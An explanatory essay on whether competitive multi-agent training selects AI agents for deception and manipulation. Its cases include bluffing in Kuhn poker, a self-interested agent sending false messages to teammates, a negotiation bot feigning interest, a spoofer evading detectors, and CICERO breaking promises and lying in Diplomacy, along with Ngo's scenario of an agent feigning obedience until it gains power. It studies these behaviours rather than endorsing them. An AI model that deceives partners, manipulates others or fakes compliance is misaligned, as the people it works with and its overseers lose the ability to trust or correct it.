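# Does competitive training among AI agents select for deception and manipulation?

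## Why competition could reward deception

In competitive training, AI agents learn by acting against one another. An agent here is a program that acts in a setting such as a board game, a market or a negotiation. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it leads to higher reward. In self-play, the best-known competitive method, an agent competes against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, gained much of its strength from self-play.

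Some tactics that work against an opponent, such as deception and manipulation, are unwelcome anywhere else. Deception means systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than truth. Manipulation means steering another agent's choices by exploiting weaknesses in how it judges or decides. If either one helps an agent win, training reinforces it, even if nobody asked for it.

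In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and deception. They think it plausible that humans evolved these traits because the traits helped in conflict. They expect the danger where developers judge agents by their performance relative to other agents, or where the agents' objectives are directly opposed, as when several of them must gain control of one limited resource. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics in the survey had not yet emerged.

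### What does the selecting

A selection pressure is anything in training or deployment that makes some behaviours persist and others disappear. For today's AI systems, the most obvious one is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, step by step, towards a better score on its training objective. Hammond and colleagues also count people's choices. Users drop an assistant that gets them worse deals, and developers replace a model that sells less. These choices affect which behaviours persist without changing the model's internals. Without any such process, competition doesn't select for any behaviour. If two chatbots that are no longer being trained haggle over a price, the result changes neither of them until somebody retrains or replaces the loser.

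Selection can act on an agent's capabilities (what it is able to do) and on its dispositions (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to lie fluently but seldom do so, and it might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. Bad dispositions can also come from training data. Models that learn from human writing pick up human habits, such as wrongly assuming that the other side's gain must be one's own loss.

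Whether lying is rewarded can depend on how agents are scored. Most bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the players gain from cooperating but also have conflicting interests. Relative reward, meaning reward for doing better than other agents, can turn it into a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Suppose a lie lowers the liar's score by one point and its rival's by three. An agent rewarded for its own score loses a point by lying, while an agent rewarded for the difference between the two scores gains two.

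An absolute reward doesn't guarantee honesty, though. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, built by Shearer and colleagues in 2023, that was rewarded only for profit. Private information and differing interests were enough for it to learn to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead the rest of the market.

The central idea about how capabilities might grow under competition comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins with a one-player version of Go. A person trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones soon learns to line the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, every improvement by one player creates a new problem for the other. An autocurriculum is a sequence of such challenges, which agents create for one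 another by adapting. Self-play makes good use of an autocurriculum because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

Hammond and colleagues write that agents in an autocurriculum keep exploiting each other's weaknesses, which forces them to fix those weaknesses. They cite agents that learned to use tools in hide-and-seek, and one that learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. They warn that if this process is left to run among deployed systems, it could build capabilities for purposes that nobody understands.

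Escalation is not inevitable. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, an autocurriculum may cycle through the same few challenges forever. Pressure from a learning opponent can even weaken a deceptive tactic such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to mislead others about demand. Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that a spoofer could adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but that its spoofing became less effective as it did so.

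An arms race might sharpen theory of mind, the ability to model what another agent believes, wants or intends. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) warns that an agent is more likely to deceive or out-negotiate people as its inferences about them become more accurate and more deeply nested. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the concern to models exploiting one another. But an agent can deceive without any model of its victim. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception that targets another agent's inferences from deception that an agent discovers by trial and error, and finds that most research on deceptive AI relies on trial and error.

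### A worked example: Kuhn poker

A very small card game shows how trial and error can lead to bluffing. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn simplified poker until he could solve it completely. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in an ante of one unit and draw a card, and the third card stays hidden. Player one may check (pass without betting) or bet one more unit. A player who faces a bet either calls (matches it) or folds and loses the ante. If both players check, or if one calls, the higher card wins.

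Suppose player one has checked. Player two always bets with a king, which cannot lose. With a queen, player two checks, because player one would fold a jack to a bet but call with a king. A jack loses every showdown, so player two can win with it only by betting and having player one fold. Let *b* be the probability that player two bluffs by betting with a jack.

Now put a queen in player one's hand and a bet on the table. Player two is equally likely to have drawn the jack or the king, but bets the king every time and the jack only with probability *b*. The chance that the bet comes from a king is therefore 1/(1 + *b*), and the chance that it comes from a jack is *b*/(1 + *b*). Calling loses two units to the king and wins two from the jack, so on average a call is worth

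(2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*).

Folding is worth −1. The two are equal when 2*b* − 2 = −1 − *b*, which gives *b* = 1/3.

If player two never bluffs, every bet means a king, and player one learns to fold the queen. Player two holds the jack in two of the six equally likely deals, once against the queen and once against the king. Against the queen, a bluff now wins one unit instead of losing one, an improvement of two. Against the king, it loses two units instead of the one lost by checking. The net gain is one unit over six deals, or 1/6 of a unit per hand. A reinforcement-learning agent that happens to bet a few jacks while exploring will collect that gain and bet jacks more often, even though its reward contains nothing about bluffing or anyone's beliefs.

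The gain shrinks as the opponent adapts. Once *b* rises above 1/3, player one does better by calling with the queen. If player one always does so, bluffing every jack costs player two 1/3 of a unit per hand. Kuhn showed that player two has only one optimal strategy, which includes bluffing the jack one time in three. It wins 1/18 of a unit per hand on average. If we remove the bluffing strategies from his payoff table and solve the remaining game, player two loses 1/18 of a unit per hand to a good opponent.

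How much a player can gain by bluffing depends on the rules. When the bet is twice the ante, a failed bluff loses as much as a successful one gains, and player two no longer earns anything by bluffing, even against an opponent who always folds the queen.

Poker leaves out much of what makes deception objectionable. Bluffing is within the rules, and every player accepts it. A single hand also puts no reputation at risk, whereas a merchant who lies to a customer may lose that customer and several others. And at equilibrium nobody is exactly fooled, because a competent player one holding a queen knows that a bet comes from the king three times in four. A player gains from an opponent's false beliefs only until the opponent catches up, so the advantage goes to whichever side adapts faster.

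### Would competition also select for honesty?

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive skills as broad as a human's, through competitive training. He predicted that if AGI emerged from a rich simulated world full of competing agents, the reward function would have little influence on its most interesting behaviour. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, might learn to form coalitions or invent ways of communicating, because they would need these skills to get food that others also wanted.

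Ngo doubted that developers could easily correct the results afterwards. Fine-tuning, a shorter period of extra training for a particular job, might teach such an agent to behave like a good chief executive. But if the agent had learned to amass resources during a very long earlier phase, it could keep that goal and pretend to obey until it had more power. He thought this was more likely than the agent dropping the goal, because pretending takes one extra inference, while dropping the goal means undoing something that training had repeatedly reinforced.

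In January 2021 he listed several claims that he thought worth investigating but did not wholly endorse. One was that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Competition with other humans plausibly led humans to develop deception, manipulation and a hunger for power. A system that learned only to answer questions might be safer and less goal-directed.

A commenter on that argument pointed out that honesty arose in the same way, so human evolution, if it counts as evidence, must count for both traits. The commenter suggested that multi-agent training might also select for honesty at the group level, because groups whose members can trust one another would do better than groups of liars. Another commenter agreed that honesty had evolved as a group dynamic but thought the conditions for it were fragile, and expected deception to win by default among AI systems because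 nothing in their training selects between groups. The kind of game seems to matter a great deal. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always sum to zero, so an honest group cannot outperform a dishonest one. Total gains can differ between groups in a mixed-motive game, which makes group selection possible.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a mixed-motive game of this sort with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each began with ten units. In every round, a donor chose how much to give to a partner, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how the partner had treated someone else in the previous round, and a little further back along the chain. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read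 the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The game ran for ten generations, with selection acting on the written strategies while the model stayed the same.

Cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it failed to take hold in two of five runs. Those two runs had opened with average donations of 44% and 47%, against 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Gemini 1.5 Flash made weak gains, and several of its runs then crashed. With GPT-4o cooperation declined in all five runs, if only slightly in absolute terms. (Hammond and colleagues, summarising the experiment, rank the last two the other way round.)

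Every population faced the same rule, survival by rank, but their levels of cooperation still differed, so competition for survival does not determine the outcome alone. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible history to a single step, cooperation weakened in the Claude populations and vanished in the Gemini ones, as one would expect if reputation sustained much of the cooperation. The experiment is less informative about deception because the agents could be stingy but could not talk to each other, and so had no way to lie.

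Hammond and colleagues propose using this sensitivity to the setting deliberately. Because an agent's behaviour reflects the incentives of the environments it learned in, they suggest training agents where cooperation is rewarded, starting with easy cases and moving on to ones that need more skill. They also propose tests that tempt agents to misbehave, for example by offering a chance to cheat a partner when nobody seems to be watching. One drawback is that the theory of mind that helps an agent cooperate also equips it to manipulate, as the Cooperative AI Foundation explains in *7 Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course.

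### Four questions for each case

An agent that deceives in a contest may have learned to do so from the contest, or it may already have had the habit. Four questions help distinguish these two cases.

1. *Did the reward depend on beating others?* Hammond and colleagues list it as an open problem whether relative reward makes agents more prone to conflict than absolute reward does. An experiment bears on that only if it varies the reward and holds the rest still.

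2. *Did training produce the behaviour, or did human data or a prompt?* In *When Agents Lie* (2026), current models from different companies made deceptive plans in repeated games with no training aimed at deception. The classification relies on the models' own statements of their private plans, which may not reflect what drove their choices. Even so, a lie in a contest between language models is weak evidence about competitive training unless someone has measured how often the same model lied before.

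3. *Did it raise the score?* Selection can favour deception directly only if deception pays. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of bidding agents, found before any competitive adaptation that explicit permission to deceive produced more lying but no more success. One strong group of models won 66% of the time with permission and 80% when the instructions did not mention deception.

4. *Did it appear outside the training setting?* A bluff that stays at the card table is a skill at cards. Hammond and colleagues ask whether the effects of competitive training persist after fine-tuning, or when an agent takes on tasks unlike those it trained on, and they had no answer in 2025. Ngo's argument needs the answer to be yes.

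## Agents that learned by playing against each other

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers trained agents against one another in simulated worlds, games and markets. These agents were far less capable than today's language models, and most could do nothing outside the setting they were trained in. They are still useful evidence, because an agent that starts from random behaviour and never sees human data cannot have copied its tricks from people.

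### Tool use that nobody asked for

The best-known autocurriculum comes from a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so agents earned nothing just for touching a box. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

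At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers could then score only by getting over the walls, and after another 75 million episodes they had learned to do this with ramps. After only about 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the shelter. Locking the ramps would not have helped them before the seekers learned to use them.

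The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could grip the box it stood on and ride it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. In an arms race, a team can benefit from a skill even while its score falls.

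Competition alone was not enough to produce all the strategies. In the standard set-up, agents trained on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play and took 34 hours to learn the ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or fewer, they never learned it. Agents also developed fewer strategies when the researchers varied the arena less between episodes.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with no opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by box positions alone, but much less when the definition included more of the environment. The competing agents had learned to move boxes without a reward based on box positions.

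To test whether the skills carried over, the researchers retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, such as locking boxes in an order the agent had to discover, these agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or first trained with the curiosity reward. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch, despite millions of episodes of building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse their learned perception but not their learned behavior.

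None of this is deception, because a shelter blocks the seekers' view without giving them a false idea of where the hiders are. The experiment is evidence about capability, since competition produced skills that the designers had neither rewarded directly nor foreseen, including one that exploited a quirk of the simulator. An agent can mislead others more easily if it has a signal that they rely on.

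### Lying to a team that cannot learn

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supplied that signal. Their agents moved around a grid. Each agent could see only its immediate surroundings, encoded what it saw as a list of numbers, and sent this list to any agents within range. The researchers first trained a whole team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the others stopped learning.

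In two of the tasks, six agents had to cover a grid, and an agent earned a point for each cell it entered that no agent had visited before. One grid was a random maze. The other had two halves joined by a single gap, with points only in the far half. In the third task, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals in a cramped warehouse where no two could occupy the same cell.

The training method made useful lies easy to find because it calculated, in effect, how a small change in a message would alter the receivers' behaviour. It favoured any action, by any agent, that earned the self-interested agent more reward than expected. But it could adjust only that agent's own network, so it influenced the teammates' actions by changing the messages they received. A deceptive agent without access to the receivers' networks would have to learn how its messages affected them by observing their behaviour.

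The self-interested agent's average reward depended heavily on whether it could send messages and whether the team could learn:

| Task | Messages blocked | Messages sent, team not learning | Messages sent, team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a maze | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering the far half | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised a selfish agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112% against a team that had stopped learning. Selfishness gave the agent no advantage without messages. In the maze, a selfish agent whose messages were blocked received less reward than its teammates, who averaged 58.6.

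Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second network, an interpreter, to reconstruct an honest agent's view from the messages it sent. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced false maps of where that agent had been and false goals. The teammates were still reading messages in the old code, and when the researchers decoded the teammates' own estimates of which cells the team had covered, those were wrong too. This suggests that the self-interested agent was misleading its teammates and hadn't just switched to a new code that the interpreter misread.

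The agent's reward was absolute, so it was not rewarded for harming or outscoring the others. The conflict came from the limited supply of cells. When the researchers gave the agent a separate half of the grid and left the communication links in place, sending messages no longer affected its reward. This is close to a controlled test of the first question, because the reward rule was the same in both cases and the agent manipulated others only when its gain was another agent's loss.

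When its teammates resumed training, they recovered to within a tenth of their original reward, and the self-interested agent ended up worse off than if it had been silent. Conflicting interests thus led the agent to lie, but lying stopped helping once its teammates could adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so the agent could not learn better lies in response. They also trained the agents separately for each task, so it is unclear whether an agent that lies about a maze would lie about anything else.

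### Reward or imitation?

Natural language gives an agent many more ways to mislead, but agents usually learn it from people, who also mislead each other. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an agent learned to deceive from competition or from human examples. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, when they trained chatbots to negotiate. Two parties had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items that added up to ten points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

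The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluently but compromised too readily. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, having it negotiate against the original and rewarding it for the points it won. They kept the original fixed because training both models made their language drift away from human language. Some versions also planned during the conversation by generating ten possible replies, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the reply with the best average result.

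In one negotiation, the two hats were worth five points each to the bot, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The bot opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it asked for only the hats and gave up the rest, as if making a concession. The bot scored ten and the human scored six. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases of feigned interest. The opening message was a demand, not a false statement, so some would call this ordinary haggling. The human wasn't fully honest either, objecting that the ball would bring them nothing though it was worth two points to them.

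Lewis and colleagues attributed the tactic to the pursuit of reward. They argued that because the workers had generally been honest, a bot that only imitated them would be unlikely to say something deceptive, even if it would win more points. In *AI Deception*, a survey of systems that have misled people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) also count the bot among those that learned to deceive.

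The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 5,808 human negotiations could be "generally honest" and still contain a fair amount of feigned interest. The planner could choose only from replies that a model trained on human dialogue had produced. The bot in the example used both reinforcement learning and planning, so the trick may have come from planning during the conversation rather than from reinforcement learning. Counts of feigned interest in the human dialogues and in those of each version of the bot would help separate these explanations, but Lewis and colleagues did not publish any.

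It's also unclear whether feigning interest helped the bot. When the bot with both improvements played the imitator, it averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, while the imitator had averaged 4.7 to their 5.8. The improved bot outscored its human partners but scored no higher than the imitator had. It reached agreement with people in 57% of negotiations, compared with about 77% for the imitator, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. These figures reflect the bot's whole style of bargaining, so they can't isolate the effect of feigned interest.

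Some of the bot's other habits seem to exploit a partner that never learned. It would repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. It also tended to begin a message by agreeing and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human data that messages beginning with agreement usually end the negotiation.

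Facebook developed the poker program Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University (Facebook, 2019). Pluribus could not have learned to bluff by imitating people, because it started from random play and was given no human games (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). After each simulated hand, its training algorithm calculated how well each alternative action would have done and made the better ones more likely. Pluribus learned to bluff occasionally for the same reason that bluffing is profitable in Kuhn's small game. Footage published by Carnegie Mellon University shows it beating a table of professionals with one massive bluff. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits, so it did not need a model of any particular opponent to bluff successfully.

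The origin of AlphaStar's feints is less certain. AlphaStar is a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map. Park and colleagues report that it learned to send forces somewhere as a distraction, without intending to attack there. But DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate human games, then had it compete in a league of other agents. It may have learned to feint from the human games and refined the skill in the league. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, but the ranking doesn't measure how much the feints contributed.

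### When detectors learn too

If deception harms its victims, competition should also reward agents that get better at spotting it. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) modelled this contest between a regulator and a spoofer in a simulated financial market. The spoofer bought shares, placed large buy orders at a price just too low to go through, and sold the shares once those orders had led other traders to raise their bids.

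Wang and Wellman wrote this strategy by hand, so training shaped how the deception was disguised but did not discover it. One neural network altered the spoofer's orders to resemble those of a market maker, a legitimate trader who offers both to buy and to sell. Another network, the detector, learned to distinguish the altered orders from a market maker's. In each of three rounds, the spoofer adapted to the latest detector, and then a new detector trained on every version of the spoofer's orders so far.

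With each new disguise, the spoofer evaded the existing detector more than 99% of the time, but the next detector caught every case. Each disguise also moved prices less, first to 50% of the original effect, then 30%, then 22%. The large, one-sided orders that had misled other traders were also the ones that exposed the spoofer. An actual market maker's orders had 15% of the original effect. The spoofer's average profit fell from 411 to 362, then 310, and finally 303. The same trades without any false orders earned 324, so by the second round the false orders were reducing the spoofer's profit.

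The result depends partly on how Wang and Wellman set up the contest. They trained the disguising network to evade detection while changing the original orders as little as possible, and did not reward it for profit or for moving prices. A network trained on profit might have found a disguise that kept more of the effect, or it might have stopped using false orders. Wang and Wellman left open whether a cleverer spoofer could do better.

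According to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls on automated traders, Byrd's later work for *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) produced a trader that discovered spoofing through reinforcement learning, along with a recogniser that discouraged it. Byrd used simulated markets, as did Wang and Wellman, who explained that hardly any real order records are labelled as manipulation. *TradeGauntlet* lists newer studies that draw on prosecuted cases, though its own experiments lack labels for manipulation.

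Keeping detectors effective may be harder outside markets. An order contains little more than a price and a quantity, whereas agents built on language models can exchange any kind of message. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that such agents could coordinate in ways that look just like innocent conversation, even to an observer who can read every message. The paper is a research agenda, and the threats it covers are mostly still hypothetical.

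## CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy rewards both keeping promises and breaking them, and players can say whatever they like to each other. Meta built an AI system called CICERO to play the game against people. Critics later cited CICERO as an AI that had learned to lie despite its designers' efforts to keep it honest.

Seven players each control a European power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Every turn begins with private, one-to-one conversations, after which all players submit their orders at once. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Evenly matched attacks fail, so players seldom get far without help. But no agreement is binding, and players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal", according to Meta AI's page about the game.

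In the games Meta used, play stopped after 1908 if nobody had won, and the players divided the score in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. The shares add to 100%, so the game is zero-sum for the seven players as a group, but any two of them can still gain by cooperating against the rest.

### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO's two main parts, a dialogue model and a planner. The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It learned general English from internet text, then learned to imitate nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. The planner chose the moves. It learned to judge positions through self-play, in games without messages.

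Meta's researchers had already tried pure self-play in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. It produced an agent that was superhuman in two-player games but did badly in games with several humans. An agent that practises only with copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human shares, and this agent's play did not fit the norms and expectations of people who might have become its allies.

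The planner therefore included a penalty for straying from human behaviour. It assumed that each player tries to maximise

*u* − *λD*,

where *u* is the player's expected score and *D* measures how far the player's choices depart from those that a model of human play would predict. The number *λ* sets the price of departing. With a large *λ* the planner predicts ordinary human play, and with a small one it predicts whatever scores best.

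The penalty still allowed new strategies. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus, a related Meta program for Diplomacy without messages, played Germany mainly as a naval power, whereas people traditionally rely on its armies.

In one of Meta's examples of how a turn worked, CICERO was playing France and had just offered to end its fight with England. Both countries would have gained by stopping.

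1. *Predict the other players.* A model of human play read the conversation and proposed likely moves for England. The planner then shifted the odds towards moves that would benefit England. If England agreed to leave the English Channel, CICERO gave an 85% chance that it would. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO put the chance of an attack at about 90%.

2. *Choose moves.* CICERO looked for the orders that did best against these predictions. It planned to withdraw its fleet in the first case and to attack in the second. It also chose a move to suggest to England, picking the one that helped CICERO most from those England seemed likely to accept.

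3. *Write messages.* The planned moves for both sides formed an "intent", and the dialogue model wrote messages to match it.

4. *Filter them.* Sixteen classifiers screened the messages for nonsense. Other filters looked for messages that contradicted the intent or gave away too much.

5. *Plan again.* CICERO repeated the process whenever it sent or received a message. When the negotiation ended, it played its most recent plan.

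Between August and October 2022, Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an anonymous online league, where it sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the score, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta waited until the research ended to tell the players that they had faced an AI.

Self-play contributed to this strength. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, CICERO averaged 32.0% of the score. That average fell to 25.8% when the researchers replaced its self-play estimates of positions with estimates learned only from human games, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

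### A promise that was sincere when sent

Human Diplomacy players lie, so a model that imitates their messages could learn to promise support while planning an attack. To prevent this, the researchers used a separate model to label each human message with the moves it implied. Before training the labelling model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on how likely the other player was to send something like "you lied to me last turn" afterwards.

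The dialogue model still learned from messages that contained lies, but a false promise of support would usually carry the label "support", so the model learned to promise support when its intent included support. During play, CICERO gave the dialogue model the orders it was actually planning. Experts who checked messages from 126 positions found that 93% fitted the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. The filter for contradictions was weaker, catching 65% of them in a test set that contained only 20.

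These measures made CICERO's messages follow its current plan, but a later plan could still depart from an earlier message. When CICERO chose its final orders, it adjusted each option's expected score slightly by adding 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that the model of human play assigned to that option, given the conversation. Suppose CICERO has promised England support, and the model now rates keeping the promise as thirty times as likely as breaking it. The logarithm of 30 is about 3.4, so keeping the promise gains an advantage of about 0.01, or one percentage point of the total score. An average player's share is about 14%. CICERO will break the promise if doing so raises its expected share by more than that one percentage point.

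CICERO would also have been unlikely to warn England. One filter estimated how the recipient would react to each of eight possible messages, and how well CICERO's planned move would then turn out. If the stakes were high enough, it discarded the three with the worst predicted results for CICERO. A message that revealed an attack to its victim would tend to be among them. The filter favoured messages that led the other player to do something useful for CICERO, though it didn't create lies.

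### The charge of planned deception

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and accused CICERO of premeditated deception, breaking agreements and telling outright lies. Meta had described it as "largely honest and helpful", and Mike Lewis, a team member who had also worked on the earlier bargaining bot, had written that it would "never intentionally backstab". *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports his explanation that CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed those plans later.

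Playing France, CICERO proposed to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England held. Germany agreed. CICERO then offered to support England there, and England accepted. Next, CICERO told Germany to move in, adding that "England thinks I'm supporting him", according to Park and colleagues. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO made England the offer after plotting with Germany.

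The order of the messages would be strong evidence if both conversations followed a single plan, but CICERO replanned between messages, and during the league a separate machine handled the conversation with each player. Each machine restarted its work only when its own player wrote, so its messages might not reflect what CICERO had since agreed with someone else. The offer to England may have matched an outdated or short-lived plan. It may also have contradicted the plan without being filtered out. In that case, the filter that scored messages by their effects would have been unlikely to remove it, since a trusting England was easier to attack.

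The remark to Germany doesn't prove premeditation, because the dialogue model had access to all of CICERO's conversations and could describe England's mistake even if the planner had never set out to cause it. Proving premeditation would require the planned orders behind each message. Still, England ended up with a false belief, and CICERO used that belief to encourage an attack. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that every message could have been technically sincere, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception when the victim suffers all the same. Whether CICERO planned the deception does matter for judging what it had learned, since an agent can break a promise just by giving it too little weight, without modelling anyone's beliefs.

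In the same game, CICERO agreed to a demilitarised zone with England, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues class this as betrayal rather than premeditated deception, and CICERO's design supports that reading. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn, and for later turns it relied on a model that imitated human intentions, so CICERO had no long-term plan behind its promise. A LessWrong commenter suggested that such a promise might be the kind of phrase that successful players use in that position.

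Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that, by this standard, changing one's mind would be dishonest even with advance warning, though it adds that CICERO never gave such warnings. In another game, a human playing Russia asked CICERO why it had attacked despite a non-aggression agreement. CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. The planner may well have predicted that, but the dialogue model received only the planned moves, not the reasons for them. The explanation could equally have been an excuse that a human player might plausibly give.

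When CICERO came back from a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have increased the player's trust. But CICERO's planner handled only moves on the board, so it could not have planned the excuse. Meta's researchers had already noticed that the dialogue model made up details about its personal life, because human players often discuss theirs, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Imitation explains the lie better than competition does. Players also falsely believed they were talking to a person, partly because Meta had chosen not to tell them otherwise.

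Meta did not contest the deception claim when the news agency AFP asked about it, as Ahmed reported in *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). The company said that CICERO was purely a research project, that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in products.

### Did CICERO lie more than people do?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often CICERO misled people in 24 new games. A few striking transcripts cannot show that rate. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the other places. CICERO won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled.

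The researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the orders that followed. If Germany offered to support England's invasion of Sweden, for example, the program checked whether Germany did so (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024). To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before the conversation and counted a success when the player switched to a suggested move.

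| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke commitments less often than people did and was about half as persuasive to humans. But it also sent about twice as many messages per player. Counted per player instead, CICERO broke an average of 1.3 commitments per game, almost as many as the human average of 1.4.

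The detector was also unreliable. Its precision was 0.51, so only about half of the messages it flagged contained broken commitments. It missed betrayals of general alliances, and it counted honest changes of plan. The comparison between CICERO and humans holds only if these errors affected both about equally.

People nonetheless suspected CICERO more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They knew an AI was playing, and by the end they had usually worked out which players it controlled, which may have made them warier. They were also poor at spotting lies, catching only five of the 45 that humans admitted telling one another. People admitted telling CICERO 273 lies, about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to other humans.

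Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether talking helped CICERO win. They ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. These three used full language, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games. The best option added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

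Messages mattered much more against agents that imitated humans. In Meta's simulations, CICERO's score against six of these agents fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it stayed silent. But the imitators responded mainly to the number of messages, and CICERO scored slightly higher (35.5%) without its intents and filters. According to the supplement, removing them let CICERO send more messages, so the higher score doesn't show that dishonesty helped.

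### What competition contributed

CICERO's dialogue model was never trained with a reward for winning. Self-play improved the planner's judgement of positions, but it took place without conversation, so a lie that won a game could not make later lies more likely. CICERO is therefore poor evidence that competition selects for deceptive language, but better evidence that an agent optimised for winning can make honest-sounding promises and then break them, because little in its planner's objective favours keeping them. Training an agent to be honest only at the moment it speaks does not prevent it from breaking its promises later.

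The planner also made CICERO harder to fool. In one position, the model of human play gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the model gave an 85% probability that the army would go to Belgium. CICERO's planner avoided this mistake by checking whether a move was worth making.

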